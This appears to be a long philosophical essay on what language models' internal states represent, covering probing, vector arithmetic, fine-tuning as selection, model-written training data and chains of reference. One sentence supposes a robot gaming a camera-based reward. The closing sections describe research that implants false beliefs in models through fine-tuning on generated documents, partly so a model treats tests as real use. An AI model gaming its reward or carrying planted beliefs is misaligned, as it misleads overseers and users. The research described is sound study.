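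The months still formed a circle in the right order when Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, even though those counts seem to produce the circle. The months' associations with other words that vary with the time of year are enough to put them in order. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse.

This explanation depends on the seasons themselves, because people ski in winter and write about it then. On Ryder's theory, a structure represents the source that explains why its inputs are correlated, so even a table of static vectors might represent the time of year. When word counts reproduce a map, a network could have learned the map from word use alone, but the map could still be about more than words, because the places helped to produce the counts.

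### A vector that turns countries into capitals

A structure inside a network can match something without affecting what the network does. In an example that Williams takes from Shea, the neurons in a brain might differ slightly in colour, and these differences might happen to match something outside the brain. The differences wouldn't represent it, partly because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, likewise holds that a relation between internal states represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network uses the relation between the states.

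The best-known candidate for such a relation is between a country and its capital. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that subtracting the static vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives roughly the vector for "Rome". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) shows how this arithmetic can follow from word counts if each attribute of a word independently affects which words appear around it.

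*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) shows that a language model uses a similar step. When GPT2-Medium answers a question about the capital of Poland, its running prediction partway through is "Poland". A later layer adds a vector that changes the prediction to "Warsaw". The researchers copied this vector and inserted it while the model was processing nonsense such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. Nothing in the text suggested capitals, but "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

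Merullo and colleagues tried this with 248 countries and territories. The right capital became the top prediction in 21.3 per cent of cases, and its average rank rose from about tenth to third. In about 37 per cent of cases, the vector had no real effect. The researchers suspect that the model had been trained on too little text about some countries to connect them firmly with their capitals.

Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama-2 uses some of the information it contains about dates. They fixed the activity of a single neuron at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written, and in each case this changed the decade it predicted.

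These experiments show that the models use the structures, which a probe alone can't show. But the vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" could be useful because it matches the relation between countries and their capitals, or because it matches the way people use the two words.

### Williams's test

No experiment of this kind could tell the grid network from the sum network, because the cells and the digits match perfectly. Places and word use match only roughly, so we can change how well a structure fits one without changing its fit to the other in the same way. Williams notes that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", although Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. Colours and word use also match only roughly. Abdou and colleagues found that colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such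 as "red" in "Red Army", tend to fit the colour space less well.

Williams proposes changing the internal geometry of one layer to fit the world more closely, then changing it to fit word use more closely, and comparing the results. Whichever change improves the model's outputs more shows which match the model relies on. Weakening that match should also harm the outputs more than weakening the other.

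The test needs a standard of success. For a purely pretrained model, as in Williams's example of Warsaw and Kraków, the standard is how probable the output is as text, not whether it is true.

Three countries are enough to show how the test works. Suppose that two pretrained models complete the sentence "The capital of this country is" for France, Australia and Nigeria. Much of their training text dates from before 1991, when Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja, and many of the writers thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia. With invented percentages, the cities compare as follows:

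| Country | Capital | City that occurs most with the country | How often the text gives each |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | 95% |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | 60% and 35% |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos | 25% and 70% |

The first model outputs whichever city its internal geometry pairs with the country. If we change the geometry to fit the capitals, the model outputs Paris, Canberra and Abuja, which match the text 60 per cent of the time on average. If we change the geometry to fit word use, the model outputs Paris, Sydney and Lagos, which match the text 67 per cent of the time on average.

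The second model starts with the real capital and then corrects for what people tend to write. For Nigeria, a later layer adds a fixed vector that changes Abuja to Lagos. If the geometry fits the capitals, this model answers Paris, Canberra and Lagos. These answers match the text 75 per cent of the time on average. If we change the geometry to fit word use, it leads to Lagos before the correction. The correction then changes Lagos to a third city that the text never gives, and the average match falls to 43 per cent.

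| | Geometry fits the capitals | Geometry fits word use |
|---|---|---|
| First model: agreement with the text | 60% | 67% |
| Second model: agreement with the text | 75% | 43% |
| First model: true answers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Second model: true answers | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

If we score the answers against the text, the test correctly shows that the first model relies on word use and the second on the capitals. If we score them against the facts, fitting the capitals gives the better result for both models, so the test can't distinguish the models.

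The result also depends on how we define word use. Here it means which city occurs most often with the country's name. If we count only the cities that follow "The capital of Australia is", word use also favours Canberra, and only the Nigeria case can distinguish the two hypotheses. If we included every probability in the text, word use would always fit best, because nothing predicts text better than the text's own probabilities. This is the distality problem again, in which the nearest cause always fits best. The test is therefore useful only for comparing the world with some limited pattern in word use, such as how often two names occur together.

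### Pushing cities across the internal map

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to Williams's test. They fitted probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from the activity of two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then changed the activity in small steps to move a probe's prediction towards or away from a city's true location.

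In one experiment, a separate classifier used GPT-Neo's final activity to predict which country a city was in. The classifier became more accurate as the researchers moved the activity towards the true locations and less accurate as they moved it away. Random changes had no effect. Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer.

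In another experiment, GPT-Neo itself had to complete sentences saying which country a city was in. After 80 steps towards the true locations, its accuracy rose by only 0.0018, or fewer than two extra correct answers per thousand cities, but 80 steps in the opposite direction reduced it to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to the best it could do.

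Williams gives two reasons why this falls short of his test. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named the true country, but GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text. People usually write the right country, so the two standards would give the same result for most cities, but the test depends on cases where they differ. The researchers also changed only the fit to real locations. Without a similar change to the fit with word use, we can't tell which fit matters more.

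The large drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. The activity can move away from the right location indefinitely but can get only so close to it, and 80 steps may have damaged much else that the model needs. Even the modest shift from Japan towards Argentina might not involve a map. If the probe adds up separate signals for each country, as Gurnee and Tegmark feared, then moving a city towards Buenos Aires would strengthen the signal for Argentina directly.

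Barenholtz's static vectors could provide the missing alternative to a map of the world. Researchers could fit one probe to cities' real coordinates and another to the same cities' positions in a space built from word counts, then move the network's activity by equal amounts towards each. The most useful cities would be those whose names suggest the wrong place. Barenholtz recommends choosing examples in a similar way for probing studies.

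### What each result would say about causes

If a pretrained model predicts better by fitting cities' real locations than by fitting only how often their names occur together, its success depends on matching those locations, even though they affected it only through text. Cases where most writers are wrong would be especially informative. A model could treat Abuja as Nigeria's capital even if most of its text called Lagos the capital, because reports about parliament and foreign embassies would point to Abuja. Abuja's actual role as the capital would explain why those reports agree, whereas the common opinion would not.

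If fitting word use improves the predictions more, the places would still be part of the structure's causal history, because they influence what people write, but the model's success would depend more directly on word use. On Williams's account, the structure would represent word use. On Ryder's theory, it could still represent the places, if they explain why the words go together. The experiment would show how the model uses the structure, but we would still need a theory to settle whether that use or the source of the pattern determines what the structure represents.

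The two changes might also improve the predictions equally. If so, the chosen examples might be too similar to distinguish the rival interpretations, or the layer might serve both purposes. For instance, it might use real distances to predict flight times and word use to predict which teams will appear in a sports report. We could check this by scoring the two kinds of text separately.

If neither change has any effect, the model may not rely on the structure, just as a brain doesn't rely on the colour of its neurons. On Williams's account, the structure would then represent neither places nor word use, although its causal history would still explain how it arose.

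A distorted map inside a language model is not enough to show that the model learned it from word counts, because networks trained on exact locations can also have distorted maps. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) trained networks on seven geometric tasks generated from the true coordinates of 5,075 cities. The networks' internal geometries varied greatly between tasks, and even between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

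## Chat models trained on ratings and results: selection as part of the causal history

Pretraining rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. But the ratings and rewards in fine-tuning can depend on whether a model's answers are true, so the facts can help shape the model. This might let its internal states represent things they couldn't come to represent through text prediction alone.

### Information and selection

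The journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, February 2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something outside language. The state must stand in a suitable causal and informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying information about that thing.

The conditions come from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain representation by function. Dretske's recruitment theory is one of them, and the others explain error in much the same way. For example, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. They also respond to Kanizsa's triangle, a figure in which people see edges that aren't there. When they do, they fail to perform that function, so they misrepresent.

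Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-trained model easily meets the condition about information, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Even word order can carry information, as when "I came, I saw, I conquered" follows the order of events. The model's link to the world is indirect, but most people have only an indirect link to enriched uranium and can still think about it.

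The condition about selection is harder to meet. Mallory has applied teleosemantics to a much simpler system than a chat model. Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* describes the project as starting with Word2Vec, a method for computing static word vectors. The project relies on the idea that a state represents how things are because some mechanisms evolved to produce it reliably and others evolved to use it.

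In Word2Vec, training produces the vectors, and a short calculation uses them to estimate which words occur near one another. The vectors for towns may carry information about where the towns are, but training kept those numbers because they helped to predict neighbouring words. The most obvious function of a vector is therefore to carry information about a word's neighbours. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is even harder to assign a function, because nothing in the training used it and researchers calculated it afterwards.

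### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that fine-tuning can select states for carrying information about the world. They illustrate it with a simplified case. Judges compare pairs of answers from a model that already follows instructions, and prefer whichever answer contains more truth and less falsehood. A method called direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Leaving out a constant that controls how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour, the method increases this quantity for each pair:

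log₂ [*p*(preferred) / *p*₀(preferred)] − log₂ [*p*(rejected) / *p*₀(rejected)]

Here *p*₀ is the probability the model assigned to an answer before this training, and *p* is the probability it assigns now. Suppose the model at first named Sydney as Australia's capital 80 per cent of the time and Canberra 20 per cent. If training brings both to 50 per cent, the quantity rises from 0 to 2.

The formula contains only the model's probabilities and a record of which answer the judges preferred, and nothing in it refers to Australia. But the judges preferred "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, so a fact about Australia helped determine how the weights changed.

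Suppose the pretrained model already had one state that tracked which city people mention most with a country, and another that tracked which city is the capital. Both lead to Paris for France, so the question about France favours neither. The question about Australia strengthens the influence of the state that tracks capitals. This state can acquire a function without changing, like the needle position that the manager of the fuel yard connected to a relay.

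On this account, a model can have states about the world even if it often makes things up. When it does, those states are malfunctioning, like a heart that beats irregularly. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the claim to subjects on which the judges emphasised accuracy. They add that rewards for helpfulness also depend on the world, because whether an answer helps depends on how things turn out for the user. But a rater who reads advice about a dripping tap usually judges whether it sounds right, without trying it.

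*Are language models rational?* (2024) also distinguishes representations from beliefs. A pretrained model's states may represent the world without being beliefs, because truth isn't part of the standard they have to meet. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness can make truth part of that standard and so turn representations into beliefs.

Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is fairly marginal. Pretraining accounts for most of what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between states that are about something and states that aren't. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about anything are separate matters. Many simple animals have such states, and a system could produce impressive outputs without them.

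The reply is sound, but it commits them to the view that content can depend on very small changes. They accept this. They imagine an untrained model that happens to have exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned one, and hold that its states are about nothing but would begin to gain content with even brief fine-tuning. Yet if the model already gives the answers that judges prefer, fine-tuning will hardly change it. The scores would then matter mainly because they would have weakened the model's states if its answers had been worse.

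### When Poland moves its capital

Williams reaches a similar conclusion by asking what task a model performs. He draws on Shea's theory, in which a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that stabilised it in the past. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the individual's own survival can stabilise a behaviour. For example, frogs snap at little black things that fly past. They kept this habit because the things were usually flies, or at least food, not because they were black, so a frog that catches a black pellet has failed.

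Training is the process that stabilises a language model's behaviour. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków. "Warsaw" remains a successful answer for a model whose only task is to predict text. But if fine-tuning has given the model the task of answering correctly, "Warsaw" becomes a failure on the day of the move, although nothing inside the model has changed.

Williams bases this difference on what caused the weights to change, since raters can mark an answer down because it is false. When researchers apply his intervention test to a fine-tuned model, they should therefore count how many of its answers are true.

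But in this example most people, including most raters, haven't heard about the move to Kraków. If a developer fine-tuned a model in the weeks after it, the raters would approve "Warsaw" and reject "Kraków".

### What the raters believe

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection to the world matters, but holds that the grounding problem remains unsolved. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the difficulty lies in the selection history. On its account, a pretrained model's states represent how words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them to the beliefs people express in text and ratings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that a model's only connections with the world are its training text, its ratings and what users type, all of which people can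 change as they like.

Suppose raters score a model's answers to 100 questions and are wrong about 5 of the questions. The most common answer in the training text is wrong for 15 questions, including those 5, where the raters believe the same wrong answer.

| What the model's answers follow | Answers the raters approve | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the text | 90 | 85 |
| The facts | 95 | 100 |
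| The raters' beliefs | 100 | 95 |

The ratings favour the facts over word use, as Williams expects and as Coelho Mollo and Millière do too, but they favour the raters' beliefs even more. If the model could already answer the 5 questions correctly, the ratings would train it to give wrong answers.

More raters help only if their mistakes are independent. If three raters are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. But if all three learned the same mistake at school, the majority is no better than one of them.

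It doesn't follow that the model's states represent raters' beliefs. The objection relies on the fact that these beliefs are closer to the reward than the truth is. A fly feeds the frog whatever anyone thinks, but a true answer earns a reward only if a rater believes it. This is the distality problem, and as with the octopus and the spring, we can't solve it by always choosing the nearest cause. For example, a child whose teacher says that whales are fish acquires a false belief about whales rather than a true belief about the teacher.

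The objection is stronger when raters' mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn. A state that followed "the capital, except where most people are mistaken" would get full marks in the table. That would be an odd thing to represent, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models may track features of the world that matter for reward even if people don't categorise the world that way. If raters also preferred confident answers, training would favour states that helped the model sound confident, whether or not its answers were true.

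It also matters whether developers correct raters' mistakes. If they check ratings against reliable sources and fix the bad ones, a rater's false belief soon loses its influence on the weights. The process that sets the rewards is then directed at the facts, which is a reason to interpret the network's internal state in terms of the facts rather than the raters' beliefs. On this view, the state's function depends partly on the developers' purposes. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that, because they count design choices as part of how artefacts get their functions. If nobody checks the ratings, it is much less clear why the facts should take priority over the raters' beliefs.

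Some ratings don't concern facts. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic outputs that its makers construct, rather than the world or the structure of language. This account fits rewards for politeness or tone well, since the makers decide what counts as polite enough, but it fits rewards for naming capitals less well, because the makers don't decide which cities are capitals.

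### Running code and checking proofs

Some rewards depend less on opinion. A developer can have a model write a program, run the program on a set of tests, and reward the model if the program passes. A rater may wrongly think a program works, but running it shows what it does.

The tests still depend on what their author believes. Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the number of days in February for any year. The model's function correctly returns 28 for 1900, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. But the person who wrote the test forgot this rule and expects 29, so the correct function fails. Running the code prevents mistakes about what the function returns, but it doesn't correct the test writer's mistake about the calendar.

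This makes running code a good basis for saying what states about programs represent, such as a state that tracks the value of a variable. If the model gets that value wrong, the program it writes is likely to fail, whatever anyone believes. For a state about the calendar, the reward is reliable only if the test is right about the calendar.

Proofs are different because numbers and other mathematical objects don't cause anything. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. With a checker, no one has to judge whether the proof is valid, although a person may still translate the theorem wrongly into the checker's language. The checker adds to the causal chain a computer that applies rules, but it doesn't connect the chain to numbers themselves.

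Rewards for correct proofs are especially poor at separating rival interpretations that are isomorphic, because a proof holds for everything that satisfies its assumptions. For example, the second player at noughts and crosses can always avoid losing, and this can be proved from the list of eight winning sets. The same proof applies to a game in which players take turns claiming digits from 1 to 9 and win by holding three that sum to 15. A model could earn any number of rewards for such proofs without any of those rewards favouring cells over digits as what it represents.

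### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can have states about the world without pictures or a body, because fine-tuning for accuracy can give a text-trained model the right functions. They also argue that pictures or a body wouldn't be enough, because a camera or a robot arm adds nothing unless training selects states for the information those states carry about the world.

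Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Training brings the vectors for a picture and its caption closer together, and pushes apart the vectors for mismatched pictures and captions. If someone has captioned a picture of a wolf "my dog", CLIP succeeds by matching the picture with that caption. They therefore doubt that CLIP's states have functions that concern animals and not just the pairing of images with text.

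This is hard to reconcile with their view of Othello. They hold that training on move lists can select states for tracking the board, because tracking the board helps to predict moves. Tracking which animal is in a picture should likewise help CLIP to choose a caption. If this indirect selection works for Othello boards, they need to explain why it doesn't work for animals in pictures. One possible reason is that the rules of Othello fix every legal move, while many different captions suit the same picture.

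Other systems, such as Flamingo and LLaVA, connect an image processor to an already trained language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such a system can inherit whatever content the language model has, but that the connection to images adds none by itself. They take the same view of SayCan, which uses a language model to break an instruction into steps that a robot can perform. For example, if someone mentions a spilled drink, the robot can find a sponge, pick it up and take it to the spill. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model's weights, so they aren't part of the model's selection history.

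They are more optimistic about models fine-tuned to control robots, such as RT-2 and the newer Gemini Robotics from Google and π-series from Physical Intelligence. These models train on images, language and movement data, and the newer ones also train on data about the position of the robot's own body. Training preserves some internal states because they help the robot bring about a result.

How much of the world this adds to the causal history depends on what counts as success. If a model is trained only to copy recorded movements, success means matching the recording, even if the person who made it missed the cup. If the model is rewarded when the cup ends up on the shelf, the cup itself helps determine how the weights change. But something still has to detect the cup, and if that is a camera, a robot might get the reward by positioning its hand so that the cup only looks as if it is on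 the shelf.

| Source of the reward | What it adds to the causal chain | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A person's judgement of the answer | The person is mistaken |
| Running code | What the program does | The test expects the wrong result |
| Checking a proof | Whether each step follows the rules | The formal statement isn't the intended theorem |
| A robot's actions | What happens to physical objects | The sensor misreports the result |

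### Correction after training

Rewards change a model only during training. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes what a model's states are about from whether a new mistake can be detected and corrected. An output is "answerable" to its target if a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces or accepts. A text-trained model can inherit answerability from people who corrected one another before or during its training, but it has live answerability only if a new mismatch can still affect its output.

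Reynolds compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One is a laboratory test with calibration standards and records that would expose an error. The other is a text-only model that produces the sentence because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the laboratory has a good way to find out if it is wrong.

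This explains what is missing in the Kraków case. The model's states may be about Poland because of its training, but once training ends, the move can't affect its answers. With a search engine, the model could find out about the move, just as a model that can run its own code can find and fix an error. Reynolds expects each addition to help only with the tasks that need it. He also predicts that human ratings will improve how well a model converses before they improve how well it tracks the facts, as we would expect if raters often judge an answer by how it sounds.

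Reynolds doesn't offer this as a theory of content, and the ability to correct mistakes needn't change what a state represents. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a search engine attached after training doesn't affect the model's selection history, and neither does SayCan's robot. Further training with the search engine could affect it, if that training kept some states because they led to successful searches.

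Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a kind of selection can also happen while a model is in use. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave models a few examples of colour words with numerical coordinates, such as "cyan" with 0, 100, 100, and then asked for the coordinates of other colours. Whether an answer is right depends on the colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that the examples define a task, and that the model's processing then favours activity suited to that task, without any change to the weights. But this stretches the idea of selection, since the model doesn't try out a state and keep it because it worked. It seems more accurate to say that training had already selected a general ability to work out tasks from examples.

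### Rivals that earn the same reward

Fine-tuning could give the two game networks different targets. Suppose each laboratory enters its network in its own club's games and rewards the network for winning. One club's referee looks for three marks in a line, and the other's adds up digits. If the networks play the same games, they earn the same rewards and remain identical.

The referees give a reason to assign the networks different functions, which pretraining did not. The first referee awarded a win because of the marks in cells, and if the club had repainted its boards, he would have kept rewarding lines rather than sums. So if a state's function depends on why it earned rewards, the grid network's states can have functions that concern the grid. If the club had actually repainted its boards during fine-tuning, the networks would have received different rewards and ended up with different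 weights, so their structures would no longer match.

Selection can't settle which of two things an internal state represents if tracking either would have earned the same reward. Sometimes one more question is enough to separate them. In France and Poland, the capital is also the seat of government, so a state earns the reward on questions about these countries whichever of the two it tracks. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but its government sits in The Hague, so a question about the Dutch capital favours a state that tracks capitals.

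In the Warsaw example, no such question could separate two interpretations of the model's internal state. The state might have the function of carrying information about Poland's present capital, or about its capital at the time of training. These were the same city throughout training, and if Poland had moved its capital during that time, both would have changed together. After the later move, the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" is false because of what its words mean. But the rewards can't settle whether the state that produced the sentence is also false or accurately records where the capital used to be.

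## Text written by other models: where information and reference come apart

The octopus on the telegraph cable learned from people who had seen springs and coconuts. Many models now learn partly from text generated by earlier models, so some sources in the causal chain have never seen anything. A model at the end of such a chain can have almost no information about a person and still use the person's name.

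### How much of the text comes from models

For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 per cent of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. Since early 2025 the share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year. They corrected for errors in detecting model-written text, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before such text was common. The share was 29.5 per cent on .com sites and about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov sites.

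*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) used a stricter measure, counting only sites whose pages were written mostly by models. These made up 4.3 per cent of a sample from the same archive between 2020 and 2025. The distinction between writing and editing matters because a page that a model has only edited may still describe what a person saw.

Developers also produce such text on purpose. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes between having a model write new text from scratch and having it rephrase existing pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study of more than 1,000 models, found that mixing one third rephrased text with two thirds ordinary web text could make pretraining five to ten times faster. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe that uses only synthetic text. In part of the recipe, models fine-tuned on model-written text write the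 training data for another model.

Rephrasing a page and writing one from scratch give the resulting text different causal histories. A rephrased page comes from one particular page in the model's input, while a page written from scratch comes from everything the model learned in training. In the second case, usually nobody can say which sources a given sentence came from.

### Ten copies of one fact

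Suppose that a biographer correctly records whether a minor painter, Clara Venn, was left-handed, and that before anyone reads the book both answers are equally likely. A model learns the answer from the biography and writes an article. A second model learns it from the article and writes another, and so on. Each article agrees with its source 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. After *n* copies, the chance that the latest article is right is

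(1 + 0.9ⁿ) / 2

where 0.9 is the difference between the 95 per cent chance of a correct copy and the 5 per cent chance of a wrong one.

| Number of copies | Chance that the article is right | Information about the painter's hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 2 | 90.5% | 0.55 bits |
| 5 | 79.5% | 0.27 bits |
| 10 | 67.4% | 0.09 bits |
| 20 | 56.1% | 0.01 bits |

On Dretske's strict definition, even the first article doesn't carry the information that she was left-handed, because his xerox principle covers only perfect copies.

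Real training data mixes copies with originals, which stops the decay. Suppose each new model learns the answer from one randomly chosen page, with 24 per cent of pages written by the previous model and the rest by the biographer. However many models follow, the chance of a right answer never falls below about 93.6 per cent, and the information settles at about 0.66 bits. If models wrote 90 per cent of the pages, it would settle at about 0.17 bits. So at the present share of 24 per cent, model-written text causes little loss of information about facts that people keep writing about. The table applies to facts that people have stopped writing about.

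The name "Clara Venn", by contrast, still refers to the painter. About a third of the tenth articles get her hand wrong, but they are still about her, just as Luke's false message about Peano was about Peano. The table depends on this, since we can count an article as mistaken only if the name in it refers to her.

After twenty copies, a theory based on information gives almost no reason to say that a model's state for "Clara Venn" is about the painter. If a model's state can inherit a word's reference at all, a theory based on chains of reference gives as much reason to say this as it did after one copy.

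### Links without intentions

Each speaker in a chain of reference might need to intend to preserve the name's reference, and a model may have no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald hold that a lack of intentions wouldn't break the chain, just as an accidental photocopy of a text wouldn't.

They also offer a rough test of whether a process passes on a feature of its input: the output should reliably have the feature when the input does, and lack it otherwise. We can adapt this to names by asking whether the article would have named someone else if the biography had been about someone else. A model that learned about Clara Venn from the biography would normally pass. Mistakes accumulate, so the whole chain is less reliable than any one link, but a name that reaches the end of it has an unbroken history.

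Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that deferring to other speakers can't replace a speaker's own intentions, though they allow one speaker to rely on another's. If Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, her report means whatever that speaker meant. But on their view a model's article means nothing, so the next model can't get any meaning from it.

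Suppose, though, that Tom first encounters the name "Clara Venn" in the tenth article and tells a friend that she was left-handed. He seems to have said something about the painter. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that Tom intends to use the name as the people behind the text used it, and that the models connect him to their use as a telephone line would. This reply seems right, but it implies that a chain of reference can run through ten links that have no intentions, as long as there are people at both ends.

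### When a name changes hands

Systematic errors can give a name a new referent, but random errors don't, because they don't come from any other person. Suppose a model treats two painters called Clara Venn as one person, though one lived in Bristol and the other, who was much better known, lived in Toronto. Its articles about the Bristol painter describe the Toronto painter's pictures and exhibitions, and later models learn only from these articles.

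Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of people's information. If he is right, the name in the later articles refers to the Toronto painter, even where they say she lived in Bristol. On his account, reference depends on where the information came from, not on how accurate it is, so it doesn't weaken as the articles become less accurate.

A model's lack of intentions matters more here than in simple copying. A person can settle which of the two women a sentence is about by having one of them in mind, but a model that has merged them has no comparable way to do so. Nor can the name in its sentences be traced to a single earlier use, as it can in a photocopy. Unless one woman clearly dominates the sources, there may be no fact about which of them the articles refer to.

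Such mergers are most likely for obscure people, because repeated training on model-written text tends to lose rare things first. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the text converges on the most common patterns and becomes less varied with each round. Researchers call this decline "model collapse".

Sampling alone can produce this effect. Suppose the Bristol painter appears in 1 of every 10,000 documents, and a model writes 10,000 new documents with the same frequencies. The chance that none of them mentions her is about 37 per cent. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't recover her name. A painter who appears in 1 document in 100 is almost certain to appear in the new documents too. Reference can therefore end abruptly when a name drops out, but it doesn't fade through repeated copying.

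Later work suggests this depends on how developers produce the text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found no decline after one round of training on rephrased pages, but found signs of collapse with textbook-style text written from scratch. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, rewarded the models that wrote their training text for staying faithful to human sources, and also found no collapse. If every round starts from human pages, a rare name can't disappear by chance while a page about that person remains in the collection.

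### Facts that were never true

The causal chain behind a training text doesn't always start with a fact. Safety researchers deliberately train models to treat false claims as true, for example to see how a model behaves when it treats a test as real use. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims, one at a time, in *Believe It or Not*. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F.

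For each claim, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true. A model then turned this description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues tested how far the new claims behaved like ordinary knowledge:

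- **Use in other tasks.** They asked for things that depend on the claim without mentioning it, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of bakeries' maintenance costs. The models usually relied on the false claim, except when it was absurd.
- **Resistance to challenge.** Telling a model that it had just learned something false, and should answer from first principles, reduced its belief only slightly. Most claims also survived a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.
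- **Internal activity.** Probes fitted to ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

Stricter probes did find differences. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and fitted probes to separate true from false, testing each probe on a subject it hadn't been fitted on. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

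*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used a method that translates a model's activity into a ranked list of words, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "mistaken". An ordinary model averaged 0.53 such words when it read a false claim and 0.01 when it read a true one. Models fine-tuned to believe a false claim averaged about 0.01 for that claim but 0.32 for false claims implanted in other models. The training had changed how each model treated one claim without removing its ability to recognise others as false.

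### What an implanted claim represents

The structure behind an implanted claim may represent nothing in the world. The 40,000 documents agree because they all came from one description. Nothing in a real kitchen explains their agreement, so on Ryder's theory its source is the description. Fine-tuning also rewarded the model for predicting the documents, so the structure succeeded by that standard.

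This answer works for invented names. Another of the false claims was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The documents attribute this claim to 2018 research by a Dr Elena Marconi, and the fine-tuned model cited her when it gave advice on a finance course. The causal history of her name ends at the description in which she was invented.

But the word "cake" traces back to people who baked cakes. If the word keeps its reference, the implanted structure misrepresents cakes, which explains why the model's oven code is faulty. The code could match the documents perfectly and still burn the cake. As in Collins's theory, one factor settles what the representation is about and another settles how it represents that thing.

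Sutradhar and Roger give a more extreme example, the claim that the *Titanic* sank near Hawaii in 1925 after hitting a whale. One of their models, given this claim in its prompt, added an account of a passenger route from Southampton to Honolulu. Invented details like these remain false claims about the *Titanic*, however many the model adds. Even on Evans's account, the name could not refer to another ship, because no other ship was the source of the details.

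Some implanted claims mix the two cases. Another example in their paper is a "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem", whose name refers to two real economists although the theorem doesn't exist.

A third possibility is that the structure represents a fiction. Slocum and colleagues tried labelling the training documents as false, in one version as fakes from "Makebelievistan". The labels weakened belief only in the most absurd claims. They also trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true. The model didn't believe the claim once they removed the instructions. So a model can learn to act out a story without believing it, but the usual method of implanting claims doesn't produce this result.

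Other evidence is less clear. The stricter probe relied partly on activity that also occurs when a model reads about hypothetical situations, so the model may treat some implanted claims a little like suppositions. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether various things were real or fictional, before and after training models on a single false claim:

| What the question was about | Average probability of "real" before | After |
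|---|---|---|
| Real things | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Famous fictions, such as Hogwarts | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| Newly invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite" | 0.008 | 0.343 |

The training made the models much more likely to treat unfamiliar fictions as real, but they still identified famous ones as fiction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they represented the implanted claim as just another fiction.

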